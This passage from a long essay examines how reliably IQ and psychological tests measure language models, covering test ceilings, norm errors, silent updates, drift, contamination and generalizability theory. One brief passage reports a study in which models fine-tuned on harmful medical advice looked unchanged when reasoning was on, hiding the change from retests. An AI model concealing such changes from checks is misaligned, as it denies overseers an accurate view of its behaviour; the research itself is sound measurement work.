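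The ceilings also limit what a forecast can mean. According to The Deep Dive, Lott predicted after testing o1 that AIs would start "breaking 140 IQ in 2026". This happened early on the public test, when Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gave GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 147 in December 2025. It can't happen on the unpublished test, where the maximum score is 136. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, analyses the website's past scores and projects them forward, but any such projection has to flatten at that maximum, or at 151 on the public test, however much the models improve.

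### How good the norms are

The norm table also contains error, because it is based on a sample of people rather than the whole population. This error is small in the middle of the scale. With a sample of 1,000 people, the standard error of the average is 15/√1,000, or about half an IQ point.

Sampling error is larger at the top of the scale, where the sample contains few people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* notes that about one person in 200 has an IQ of 138 or more. A random sample of 1,000 should include about five of them, but by chance it might well include three or eight. If three people reach a given number of right answers, the table assigns that number an IQ of 141, and if eight do, it assigns 136. An IQ of 151 occurs in about one person in 3,000, so most samples of 1,000 contain nobody at that level. A publisher who prints such a score has usually extended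 the curve beyond the data.

Even a large norm sample gives biased scores if it doesn't represent the population the test is meant for. Suppose a publisher norms a test on visitors to its website, who would average 110 on a properly normed test. The average visitor then gets an IQ of 100, and everyone else's score is also about 10 points too low. In the NoVo vocabulary study, the bias made scores too high, because the norm sample included many non-native English speakers.

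The size of such a bias is hard to guess for people recruited online. Astral Codex Ten discusses a survey of crowdworkers, who ought to be roughly average. Their reported scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, averaged 1350, which corresponds to an IQ of about 134. Whether these people were unusual or their reports were wrong, a norm table made from their answers would need checking against a representative sample.

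Errors in the norms affect every model scored with the same table. They can make all the scores too high or too low compared with people's, but they can't change which of two models solved more puzzles. Running the test more times or adding items wouldn't reduce these errors.

Some recent IQ figures for AI come from benchmark results rather than a norm table. The website AI IQ, described in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, converts results on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks into IQs using what it calls "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". Its creators chose these curves and set lower ceilings for benchmarks that seemed easy or likely to be in the training data. More runs could make the benchmark results more precise, but the IQs would still depend on the curves.

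*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, from 2026, derives IQ scores from rarity instead. In the United States, a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad occurs about once in every 8 million births. The post converts this to a "Math IQ" of 177 and assigns that score to the AI systems that got perfect scores in July 2026. The arithmetic is right, but the conversion assumes that the people who reach each level are exactly the most able. Most people never train for the Olympiad. A national team also has only six places, so the post's figure of 170 for making the American team would be the same if ten times as many students could solve the problems.

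### How Tracking AI arrives at its scores

Lott first gave the models matrix tests as images. Several failed, but he noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. So he described all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words, aiming for enough detail that an intelligent blind person could draw them. He gave each model the test twice and compared the results with those of a million simulated guessers. The comparison is a good check on whether a model did better than chance, but it doesn't provide a margin of error for the model's IQ.

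The procedure has since become more regular. Lott explains in *About TrackingAI* that a "verbal" entry on the website receives the questions as text and a "vision" entry receives them as images, even when both use the same underlying model. The main chart normally shows the average of a model's seven most recent runs of a test, or of fewer if there aren't seven yet. He reports the two tests separately and warns that a test can't rank models that have reached its ceiling.

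Press accounts have confused the IQ test's prompt with one from the website's other project, a test of political opinions. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* describes a prompt in which the model chooses between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" and justifies its choice in a few sentences. Matrix puzzles can't be answered that way, and Lott's own description shows that the prompt belongs to the political test.

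CryptoSlate is right, however, that the scores came without standard deviations or confidence intervals. Seven runs are enough to calculate a rough standard error for the average. It would cover only the variation between runs, but it would be better than nothing. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals with its own capability index, which combines other benchmarks. For o3, OpenAI's leading model of spring 2025, the index is 147.1 and the interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5. (This is not an IQ, although the numbers look like one.)

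Lott's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that readers can compare the models' answers to each question on the public Mensa Norway test and see what percentage of vision models got it right. Outsiders could use these records to estimate how much a score depends on particular puzzles, for instance by scoring the odd-numbered and even-numbered ones separately. Only Lott can do this for the other test, because its questions and answers are private.

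The table lists scores from the website as news outlets reported them. The 2025 scores are from April, except for the image scores of GPT-4o and o3, which are from June, and those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which are from December.

| Model | Year | Public test, text | Public test, images | Unpublished test, text | Unpublished test, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 95 | 63 | 64 | – |
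| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 106 | – | 97 | – |
| o1 Pro | 2025 | 122 | 86 | 107 | 97 |
| o3 | 2025 | 136 | 86 | 116 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2025 | 147 | 135 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 150 | 145 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | – | – | 136 | 136 |

Some of these figures are better documented than others. The 86 for o3 with images comes from a post on the anonymous blog mr-branding, *From OpenAI's o3 to Grok-3 Vision* (2025). The 145 for GPT-5.4 Pro with images comes from Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). Pulse calls it the highest score in the world, but CryptoSlate had reported 150 for the text version the same month.

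### Four scores for o3

CryptoSlate reported o3's public score as 136 on April 17, 2025, the day after the model's release. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) reported 135 on June 5, and Electronics360's *How smart are AI models?* (2025) reported 133 on July 1. On the straight-line conversion, the three-point drop equals one fewer right answer, 29 instead of 30.

Variation between runs could easily produce that decline. If o3 had an 86% chance of solving each puzzle, its scores on single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 IQ points, and averages of seven runs would have a standard deviation of 2.3. Two such averages would typically differ by about 3 points. A more consistent model would vary less, so the decline might also reflect some real change, but three published numbers aren't enough to tell.

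Their closeness is weak evidence of precision too. All three reports used the same website and the same 35 puzzles. Two rolling averages taken one run apart also share six of their seven runs, so they will nearly agree even if individual runs vary a lot.

In April, o3 scored only 116 on the unpublished test, which CryptoSlate describes as 100 pattern-recognition questions written to avoid anything in the models' training data. The standard error for o3 is about 6 IQ points on the public test and might be 4 or 5 on a test of 100 questions, so the standard error of the difference would be 7 or 8. The choice of items alone therefore probably doesn't explain the 20-point gap between o3's scores on the two tests.

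The unpublished test may be harder. SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that the test was designed to match Mensa Norway in difficulty, but people are poor judges of difficulty, and checking the match would require giving both tests to the same group of people. The tests may also convert scores to IQ differently, as their ceilings of 151 and 136 suggest. Another possibility is that o3 may have been trained on the public puzzles.

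The other models provide a little more evidence. If the unpublished test were just harder or more strictly scaled, every model should lose a similar number of points on it. With text, GPT-4o lost 31 points, o3 lost 20, o1 Pro lost 15 and Llama 4 Maverick lost 9. The average loss is 19, and the choice of items could produce differences about as large as those between the models and this average. A test roughly 19 points harder would therefore explain these four results fairly well, even if the models had not memorised any answers.

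It doesn't explain why o1 Pro scored 11 points higher on the unpublished test when given images. Perhaps the public puzzles are easier in Lott's written descriptions than as pictures, or the models had seen written discussions of those puzzles. The 86 may also partly reflect an unlucky set of puzzles, since its standard error is around 8 or 9 points.

A more robust result in the Deep Dive is that o1 kept a clear lead over the other models on the unpublished test. Memorised answers to the public puzzles can't explain that lead. o1's score is much less certain than its ranking, because the score depends on the test's difficulty and scaling, while the ranking mostly doesn't.

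For today's best models, the gap between the two scores is even less informative. A model that answers every question on both tests correctly scores 151 on one and 136 on the other, and this 15-point difference comes entirely from the tests' different ceilings.

### Descriptions against pictures

Comparing the text and image versions of one test avoids most of these problems, because both versions have the same puzzles, norms and ceiling. In April 2025, o1 Pro scored 122 with text and 86 with images. The difference is about 12 puzzles out of 35, far more than variation between runs would normally produce.

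o1 Pro did much better when somebody had already described the puzzles, but its trouble reading the images may not be the only reason. A description such as "a black circle in the top left corner, and two in the next square" also picks out number and colour as the features that matter, which is part of what a person has to work out in a matrix puzzle. To test whether the errors come from reading the images or from the reasoning that follows, a researcher could ask the model to describe each picture first and then check whether the mistakes were already in its description.

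Electronics360 misreads the same chart when it says the top models are text-only and can't process images. The labels refer to how Lott presented the questions, and o1 Pro appears both near the top of the list as a text entry and much lower as an image entry.

The image score is the fairer one to compare with people's scores, because the norms come from people who looked at pictures. The text version is a different test, and nobody has published human norms for it. People would probably find a written description of a grid of nine complicated figures harder than the pictures, in which case norms for the text version would give the models even higher IQs. The IQs would be lower if the descriptions gave away the patterns.

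Some of the early image scores were no better than guessing. Voronoi lists GPT-4o at 63 and xAI's Grok-3 Think at 60 with images, while random answers would average 63.5. GPT-4o scored 95 with text, so its low image score is weak evidence of how well it could reason when the puzzle was in words.

The difference has since narrowed, to 12 points for GPT-5.2 Pro on the public test. GPT-5.6's text and image versions both scored 136 on the unpublished test. Because 136 is the maximum score, one version could still be considerably better than the other.

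## Retesting months later: changed models and familiar questions

A person who retakes a test after eight months has grown older, learned new things and may remember some of the questions. A language model doesn't change in these ways as long as its parameters, which are numbers in a file, stay the same. But most researchers don't have the file. They send prompts to a company, and the company can change the model behind a name. Psychologists can take for granted that they are retesting the same person, but researchers who retest a model need to check that it is still the same one.

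### When a model is still the same test-taker

| What the researcher tests again | What may differ the second time | What a different score could mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A downloaded copy of an open-weight model | The random draws, the hardware, the software that runs the model | Noise between runs, or a change in the researcher's own set-up |
| A hosted model under an unchanged name | All of these, plus the parameters, filters and hidden instructions | Noise, or a change that nobody announced |
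| A model's successor | Everything | Another test-taker |

Giving the same test to a model's successor isn't a retest. If GPT-5.6 scores higher than GPT-5.4 did, it may well be the better model, but the difference isn't evidence about how reliable either score is.

Retesting is harder with hosted models because they may undergo silent updates, which Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define in *Silent Updates* as undisclosed changes that materially affect what users get. A company can make such a change without altering the model's parameters, by rewriting the *system prompt* (standing instructions added to every conversation), adjusting a safety filter or routing some requests to another model. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on what they disclose. All nine offered model names with a date or version number, but only two published a list of which dated version each general name currently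 stood for. None of the seven that also ran a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. If a paper reports a score for "deepseek-chat" without a date, readers can't tell which release was tested. A dated name is better, but it doesn't prove which model was tested, since Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one in its published evaluations.

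*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often hosted models change. The study sent requests to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities for a single token. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed. The study found 37 suspected changes across 29 models. Of the changes, 34 were in open-weight models, so a model that anyone can download may still change when a company hosts it. Some of these changes could be too small to affect a test score, because the method detects shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer the same.

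A change can also affect one score and not another. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports daily tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, starting in mid-September 2026, that repeated the same prompts and asked how recent the model's training data was. It usually answered January 2026, but on six of 29 days it answered the end of August. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but on those six days its comments were also about 16% longer and it rated a set of political reforms as having smaller effects. The researchers therefore suspect that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. Its ratings of presidential actions hardly changed, so a retest on one of those days could have missed the difference if it used only those questions.

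Even on the same day, a model can behave differently depending on how it is accessed. Researchers usually use its *API*, the connection other software uses, while the public uses the chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared how consistently models repeated their answers through each. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking's retest agreement was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the chatbot. Most of the gaps were much smaller, and only 16 of 63 comparisons remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

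### Telling drift from noise

A researcher who finds a different score in October than in August needs to know how much two August scores would have differed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this check a null test, in which the researcher takes two samples from the same unchanged model and measures how far apart they are.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) shows why the check matters. Its researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and found more good behaviour than bad in the model's conversations. Another team's results from August, under the same model name, had shown about ten times more bad behaviour than good. GPT-4o's results were roughly equal in both months, which makes it less likely that the GPT-5 gap came from differences in how the two teams ran the benchmark. GPT-4o is an incomplete control,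 though, because GPT-5 might vary more between runs.

Conversely, a stable score doesn't show that the model hasn't changed. Kaplan trained copies of a small open-weight model on medical advice, with different shares of it deliberately harmful. When the copies reasoned before answering, those trained on up to three-quarters harmful advice gave answers to safety questions that looked the same as those of a copy trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice. Training had changed the parameters, but a retest with reasoning on, the model's usual setting, would not have shown it.

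### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

The best-known measurements of drift are now mainly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1. OpenAI offered both versions through its API, so the study compared known versions. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

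| Task | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this number prime? (told to reason step by step) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Is this number prime? (no such instruction) | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Programs that ran exactly as the model wrote them | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs after removal of any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions from the US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Half of the 1,000 numbers in the first row's test were prime, and the June version called about 99% of all the numbers composite. That earns about 50% regardless of mathematical ability, so the drop does not establish that the model became worse at mathematics. The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer was 4 characters long, compared with 638 in March. When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, the score fell by less than 9 points instead of 33.

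In the programming test, the June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which made the testing software reject them. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version did better than the March version, reversing the original result. As with the unreadable answers discussed earlier, much of the measured change was in how the model presented its answers.

Scores changed least on the task most like an IQ test, a set of 467 abstract puzzles with coloured grids, which the researchers gave the models as arrays of numbers. Both models improved by only about 2 points. Total scores on the medical exam also changed modestly, although 12.2% of GPT-4's individual answers were different.

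Chen and colleagues also measured how much GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions varied between runs of the same version. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than the variation between runs could explain.

### Questionnaires after five days and after eight months

To measure temporal stability, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models the same personality questionnaires twice, five days apart. They treated the two occasions like two raters and calculated how well the item answers agreed. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other six models in June 2024, and report that no model was updated between its two sessions. The results therefore mostly reflect noise between runs, although the paper's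 subtitle refers to "limited temporal stability".

Agreement differed widely between models. It was at least fair, and distinguishable from zero, on 17 of 21 scales for Llama 3 and on 16 for GPT-4o, but on only six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini. These agreement coefficients can make a score look less stable than it is. GPT-4 got exactly the same score for conscientiousness on both days, even though its answers to the 12 items agreed less than chance would predict. The coefficient can also be zero when a model gives nearly the same answer to every item, because the answers then barely vary.

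According to Lin, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo every two weeks for about four months, during which OpenAI released a new version, and found that its Big Five scores stayed stable.

The longest retest, from July 2026, came eight months after the study that gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) reported it in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. They retested the 41 models that were still available, repeating items from the original questionnaires with the same wording and settings, including a temperature of 1 and a fresh session for each item. From these items they scored two 24-item scales. One measures how readily a model claims distress, loss of control and other things that assistants learn in training to deny. The other measures how readily it claims warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning.

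On both scales, the old and new scores correlated at 0.93. The 58 single items correlated at 0.56 on average, and the middle 80% of them ranged from 0.39 to 0.76. That average is close to the 0.53 correlation between identical items in duplicate questionnaires in the original study. Eight months therefore made no visible difference beyond the noise in a single answer, and averaging 24 answers removed most of that noise.

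This is good evidence that models keep their relative positions on these two scales. It is weaker evidence about any one model, because changes in a few models barely lower the correlation. If companies had swapped two of the 41 models for others with unrelated scores, a correlation of 0.98 would have fallen only to about 0.93. The correlation also would not change if every model's score shifted by the same amount. The nine models that had disappeared might also have been less stable than the rest.

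### The nearest thing to an IQ retest

None of these retests used an IQ test. No published study seems to have given a model an IQ test and repeated it several months later under fixed conditions. The scores that news outlets reported for o3 between April and July 2025 come close, but readers can't distinguish drift from noise without the individual runs.

In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) repeated some cognitive tasks, typing them into ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, on June 1, 2 and 9 and July 10, 2023. In one task, the test-taker has to find a word that goes with three others, such as "soda" for "fountain", "baking" and "pop". GPT-3.5 solved between two and ten of the 22 items (9% to 45%). On five insight problems, its score ranged from 1.5 to 3.5.

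Chance alone would not usually produce such a wide range on the word task. If the model had a 27% chance of solving each item, the best and worst of four runs would typically differ by about four items, but they differed by eight. Some of the extra spread may come from the marking, since Speed gave no credit for a right word with a wrong explanation. The service may also have changed. On June 12 GPT-3.5 pretended to be human through nearly all of a 567-item clinical questionnaire, but on July 28 it began to refuse, citing ethical reasons, and Speed gave up at item 190. Speed did not calculate a reliability coefficient, and four sittings would have been too few to estimate one precisely.

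### How much people gain from practice

People tend to score higher when they retake an intelligence test, as the WAIS-IV's publisher found. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) lists the average gains in full-scale IQ for three editions of the Wechsler test, including the WAIS-5, which replaced the WAIS-IV in 2024.

| Edition | Youngest adults | Middle age groups | Oldest adults |
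| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAIS-III | 5.7 points | 5.1 and 3.9 | 3.2 |
| WAIS-IV | 4.6 | 4.4 and 5.0 | 3.9 |
| WAIS-5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The WAIS-5 figures come from 201 people who took the test twice, an average of 29 days apart. Their two scores correlated at 0.93, the same as in the eight-month retest of models, even though most age groups gained nearly 4 points. Practice helps most on nonverbal tasks because the kind of problem is familiar the second time.

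Test publishers have to allow for practice when they compare editions. For the WAIS-5, 186 people took both the new test and the older WAIS-IV in counterbalanced order, some starting with one and some with the other. They averaged 101.6 on the WAIS-IV and 99.7 on the WAIS-5, so the new norms were about 2 points stricter. If everyone had taken the WAIS-IV first, a practice gain of 4 points would have raised the WAIS-5 average and made the new norms look 2 points more lenient. The stakes can be much higher for individuals. In some American death penalty cases, a few IQ points help decide whether the defendant counts as intellectually disabled. Winter and colleagues describe a prisoner whose nonverbal IQ rose from 74 to 86 within nine months of a first test.

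Some of the gain from retesting comes from remembering particular questions, and some from knowing how such tests work. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reviews meta-analyses in which people gained 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations (about 6 IQ points) when they retook an identical test, and 0.22 to 0.23 (a little over 3 points) when they took an alternate form. About half of the gain therefore carries over to new questions. But when the new questions differed only superficially from the old ones, the gain was often almost as large as on an identical test. According to *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, scores on many kinds of ability test rise until about the third sitting and then level off.

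### When the successor has seen the questions

A model with fixed parameters doesn't gain from practice in a fresh session, however often it has taken a test. Its successor might, because people post test questions and answers online, and a company may collect those pages as training data. The presence of test items or close copies in training data is called *contamination*. It is the closest equivalent to practice, but its effect can be far larger because the training data may include the answer key.

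Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 10 of the 35 puzzles in a test, and these are neither easier nor harder for it than the rest. If it can solve a share p of fresh puzzles, memorisation adds 10 × (1 − p) right answers on average. At 3 IQ points per answer, as in the rough conversion for Mensa Norway, the effect is:

| Share of fresh puzzles it can solve | Expected score without memorised answers | With 10 memorised answers | Extra IQ points |
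| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10.5 | 17.5 | 21 |
| 60% | 21 | 25 | 12 |
| 95% | 33.3 | 33.8 | 1.5 |

This is a *systematic error*: it pushes every run's score in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. A hundred runs of the 60% model would give a very precise average of about 25, which is still four answers too high. The last row shows that a very strong model gains little from memorised answers, because it would have solved most of the puzzles anyway.

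To measure contamination, a researcher can compare a model's scores on published and fresh items. The fresh items may be harder, so people who have seen neither set should take both:

contamination effect = (model's score on published items − its score on fresh items) − (people's score on published items − their score on fresh items).

If a model gets 80% of the published items and 65% of the fresh ones, while people get 60% and 55%, the model's drop is 10 percentage points larger than people's, and that difference is the estimated effect of memorisation. The estimate assumes that whatever makes the fresh items harder for people makes them equally hard for the model. One check is to give both sets of items to an open-weight model downloaded before the test was published. If it shows the same 15-point gap, memorisation can't be the reason for the gap.

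o3 scored 20 points higher on Tracking AI's public test than on its unpublished one. Nobody has reported how people score on both tests, so we can't tell how much of that gap comes from contamination and how much from a difference in difficulty.

Altering published items takes less work than writing new ones, but the results are harder to interpret. If the changes are superficial, a model that memorised the original may still recognise the altered version, much as people keep most of their practice gain on near-copies. Comparing scores on the two versions then underestimates contamination. The comparison may overestimate contamination if the changes alter the meaning. Lin cites a false-belief story on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. As with the glass box in the Sally-Anne story, the model may have repeated a memorised answer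 or overlooked a word.

Asking a model whether it has seen a question is not a reliable check for contamination, because a model has no dependable record of its training data. Speed tried this with the insight problems and found no relationship between the model's claims of familiarity and its success. This result is therefore only weak evidence against contamination.

Test items that are new at the first test may also be in a model's training data by the retest. To avoid contamination, Chen and colleagues used the 50 newest easy problems on LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, six months before the June 2023 retest. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score on these problems rose from 52% to 70% between versions. This may be a real improvement, but the study didn't test whether the newer version had trained on any of the solutions.

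## Dividing the variance among runs, wordings, questions and models

The run, the wording and the choice of puzzles can all add error to a language model's IQ score. A study that varies only one of these can't show how the errors combine, or which of them a researcher should spend money on reducing. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced a method for studying them together, *generalizability theory*, in 1963. The researcher varies several conditions in one experiment, estimates a variance component for each, and uses the components to predict the error of other designs, including untried ones.

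### Splitting the error term

Classical test theory has a single error term, which generalizability theory splits into parts. Suppose several models take the same test in the same set of wordings, with a few runs of each wording. Every score is then a sum:

score = μ + M + W + MW + E.

- μ is the average over all models and wordings.
- M is how far this model's true score lies above or below that average.
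- W is how much this wording raises or lowers every model's score.
- MW is the extra effect of this wording on this particular model.
- E is whatever was peculiar to this run.

V(M), V(W), V(MW) and V(E) are the variances of the last four parts. A researcher who also varies the items adds terms for them in the same way. The most important is usually the term for a model being unusually good or bad at particular items, and its variance shrinks as the test gets longer.

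Researchers separate these sources of variance by subtraction. Suppose one model takes a test in ten wordings, with three runs of each. The variance among runs of the same wording averages 9. The average scores for the ten wordings have a variance of 19. Run noise accounts for 3 of that, because averaging three runs divides the run variance by three. The remaining 16 comes from the wordings. With several models, researchers can split the wording variance into a part that all models share and a part that differs between them.

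Subtraction can also give a negative answer, which is impossible for a variance. If the averages had a variance of only 2, the estimate for wording would be −1. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero, but this only means they couldn't distinguish the effect of wording from noise in that experiment.

### Ranking models and comparing them with people

A wording that costs every model three points doesn't change their ranking, as long as they all received it. It does change how they compare with people, because the human norms come from the original wording. Generalizability theory therefore has two kinds of error. With k wordings and n runs of each, their variances are

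relative error = V(MW)/k + V(E)/(k × n)

absolute error = V(W)/k + V(MW)/k + V(E)/(k × n).

Each has its own reliability coefficient:

generalizability coefficient = V(M) / (V(M) + relative error)

dependability coefficient = V(M) / (V(M) + absolute error).

The generalizability coefficient is the right one for ranking models, and the dependability coefficient is for cases where the level of the score matters, as it does with an IQ, which places a model on the human scale. The dependability coefficient is never the higher of the two. Like any reliability coefficient, both also depend on how much the models in the group differ.

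### Ten runs or ten wordings

This example reuses the variances above, 16 for wording and 9 for runs, and treats them as squared IQ points. A researcher with money for ten runs can give one wording ten times or ten wordings once each. The last column adds an item error of 6 IQ points, roughly the figure for o3 on the Mensa Norway test.

| Design | Wording and run variance | Standard error | With item error added |
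| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wording, one run | 16 + 9 = 25 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| One wording, ten runs | 16 + 9/10 = 16.9 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 16/10 + 9/10 = 2.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 |

Running ten wordings once each gives a more reliable score than running one wording ten times, because it averages out the error from wording as well as the error from runs. The only extra work is writing the wordings and checking that they are equivalent. The researcher can also estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the ten scores by √10. To tell how much of the spread comes from wording and how much from runs, the researcher has to run at least some wordings twice.

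The item error stays at 6 points in all three designs because every run uses the same puzzles. Once the researcher has averaged over ten wordings, nearly all the remaining error comes from the items, so only adding more puzzles will help. Doubling the number of puzzles would halve the item variance from 36 to 18 and reduce the total error from 6.2 to about 4.5 points.

The two coefficients are close in this example. Suppose all models share 4 of the 16 points of wording variance, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 IQ points. For one wording and one run, the generalizability coefficient is 100/121, or 0.83, and the dependability coefficient is 100/125, or 0.80. With ten wordings, both are 0.98.

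All of this assumes that the researcher wants to know how the model does with any reasonable wording. For a company that will use only one prompt, wording is a *fixed* condition instead of a *random* one. Ten runs of that prompt would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, not counting error from the choice of items.

### Uses for a plastic bottle

The largest experiment of this kind on a psychological test used the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks people to think of unusual uses for an everyday object. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and collected 100 answers to each prompt from each model, for a total of 12,000. They ran the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in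 December 2025 at their default settings.

Each answer was a list of ideas. An automated scoring system rated every idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each list. They also counted the ideas in each list, a measure psychologists call fluency. The table breaks down the variance in the two scores.

| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
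| Models | 41% | 51% |
| Prompts | 36% | 4% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of one model with one prompt | 11% | 34% |

Grok 4.1 illustrates the third row. It ranked first of 12 models for originality when told that it was the most creative person on the planet, but eleventh when told to think step by step. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every prompt. A creativity ranking based on one prompt could therefore be badly wrong about Grok even if it was about right for Gemini.

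When a researcher tests a single model, there is no variance between models, so the share due to runs has to be recalculated. For originality, runs then account for 10.6 of the remaining 59.1 percentage points, or 18%, and prompts for the other 82%. For fluency, runs account for 69%. Based on the same answers to the same prompts, the advice would therefore be to add prompts when measuring originality but runs when measuring fluency.

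The 36% for prompts is not an estimate of wording error, however, because half of the ten prompts were deliberate strategies for getting better answers. One gave an example, one suggested thinking across fields such as art and survival, one said to avoid generic ideas, one asked for step-by-step thinking, and one assigned the creative persona. Coaching people in these ways would change the test they were taking. Only four prompts were light edits of the plain instruction, with changed phrasing, format or order, or with spelling mistakes.

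Based on the published averages, switching among all ten prompts changes a typical model's average originality by a standard deviation of about 0.20 points on the five-point scale, while switching among only the plain instruction and its four light edits changes it by about 0.08. Running the same prompt again changes it by about 0.09. So among these five prompts, which are closer to true wording variants, wording and repeated runs contribute about equally to the variation in scores. The 0.08 may overstate the effect of wording, because the rephrased prompt asked for ideas that "go beyond typical uses" and the plain instruction did not.

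The fluency figures are also easy to misread because a few models that list very many ideas supply most of the variance. Given the plain instruction, GPT-5.1 produced an average of 216 ideas, with a standard deviation of 132 between runs, while Gemini 3 Pro produced 13, with a standard deviation of 3. The 34% for runs is therefore a poor guide to how much a model like Gemini varies. Prompts explain only 4% of the variance because the total is so large, even though the persona prompt reduced the average number of ideas from 58 to 20. No prompt included a request for as many ideas as possible, so the count mostly reflects how long a list each model writes by default.

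Haase and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals, such as 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompts' share of the variance in originality. They calculated these intervals by resampling the 100 answers within each combination of model and prompt. The intervals therefore describe only the uncertainty from runs, for these 12 models and ten prompts. Another ten prompts could easily give a share far outside them.

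The experiment also can't estimate item error, because the plastic bottle was its only item. Haase and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of object had little effect on creativity scores, but they didn't test this. Researchers who apply generalizability theory to people's creativity tests vary the questions. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, for instance, treats raters, task types and individual items as separate sources of variance.

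### Why agreement between runs can mislead

Researchers who check reliability at all often run one model with one prompt several times and report how well the runs agree. Kishore's (2026) tutorial for applied linguists, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how this can go wrong. In the data, three language models mark 120 short texts by learners of English, so the models are examiners here rather than test-takers. Each model marks every text five times with each of four wordings of the marking instructions, for a total of 7,200 marks.

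The five runs of each model with each prompt agreed very well, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. But when differences between prompts and between models counted as error, the generalizability coefficient for a single mark was only 0.74, and the dependability coefficient was 0.67.

The whole gap comes from one set of numbers that changes sides. The true differences between the texts had a variance of 1.089 and the runs a variance of 0.108. The particular likes and dislikes of each prompt, each model and each combination of the two added 0.278. When the researcher reruns one model with one prompt, these preferences are the same every time, so they look like true differences between the texts:

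(1.089 + 0.278) / (1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108) = 0.93.

If another model or prompt would have been just as acceptable, the 0.278 is error:

1.089 / (1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108) = 0.74.

Five runs instead of one would raise the 0.74 only to 0.78, while four marks from two prompts and two models would raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances before generating the data, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't evidence of how large the errors are in practice.

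Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found a more extreme version of the same pattern in real data on preferences rather than ability. The study asked eight models how they felt about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or doing repetitive work, using five methods, five times each. The methods included choosing between two outcomes, giving up points to avoid one, and stating an exchange rate. Only five models gave enough usable answers for the analysis. Hung wanted to measure each model's own pattern of preferences across the outcomes.

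The generalizability coefficient was 0.35 with all five methods and five repeats, and 0.05 with one method used once. Doubling the repeats to ten would raise the 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the methods would raise it to 0.52. A researcher who used only one method could not get above 0.12, however many times they repeated it. However, these methods differ much more than two wordings of a vocabulary question do, so the result is closer to a comparison of different tests than to a measure of wording error.

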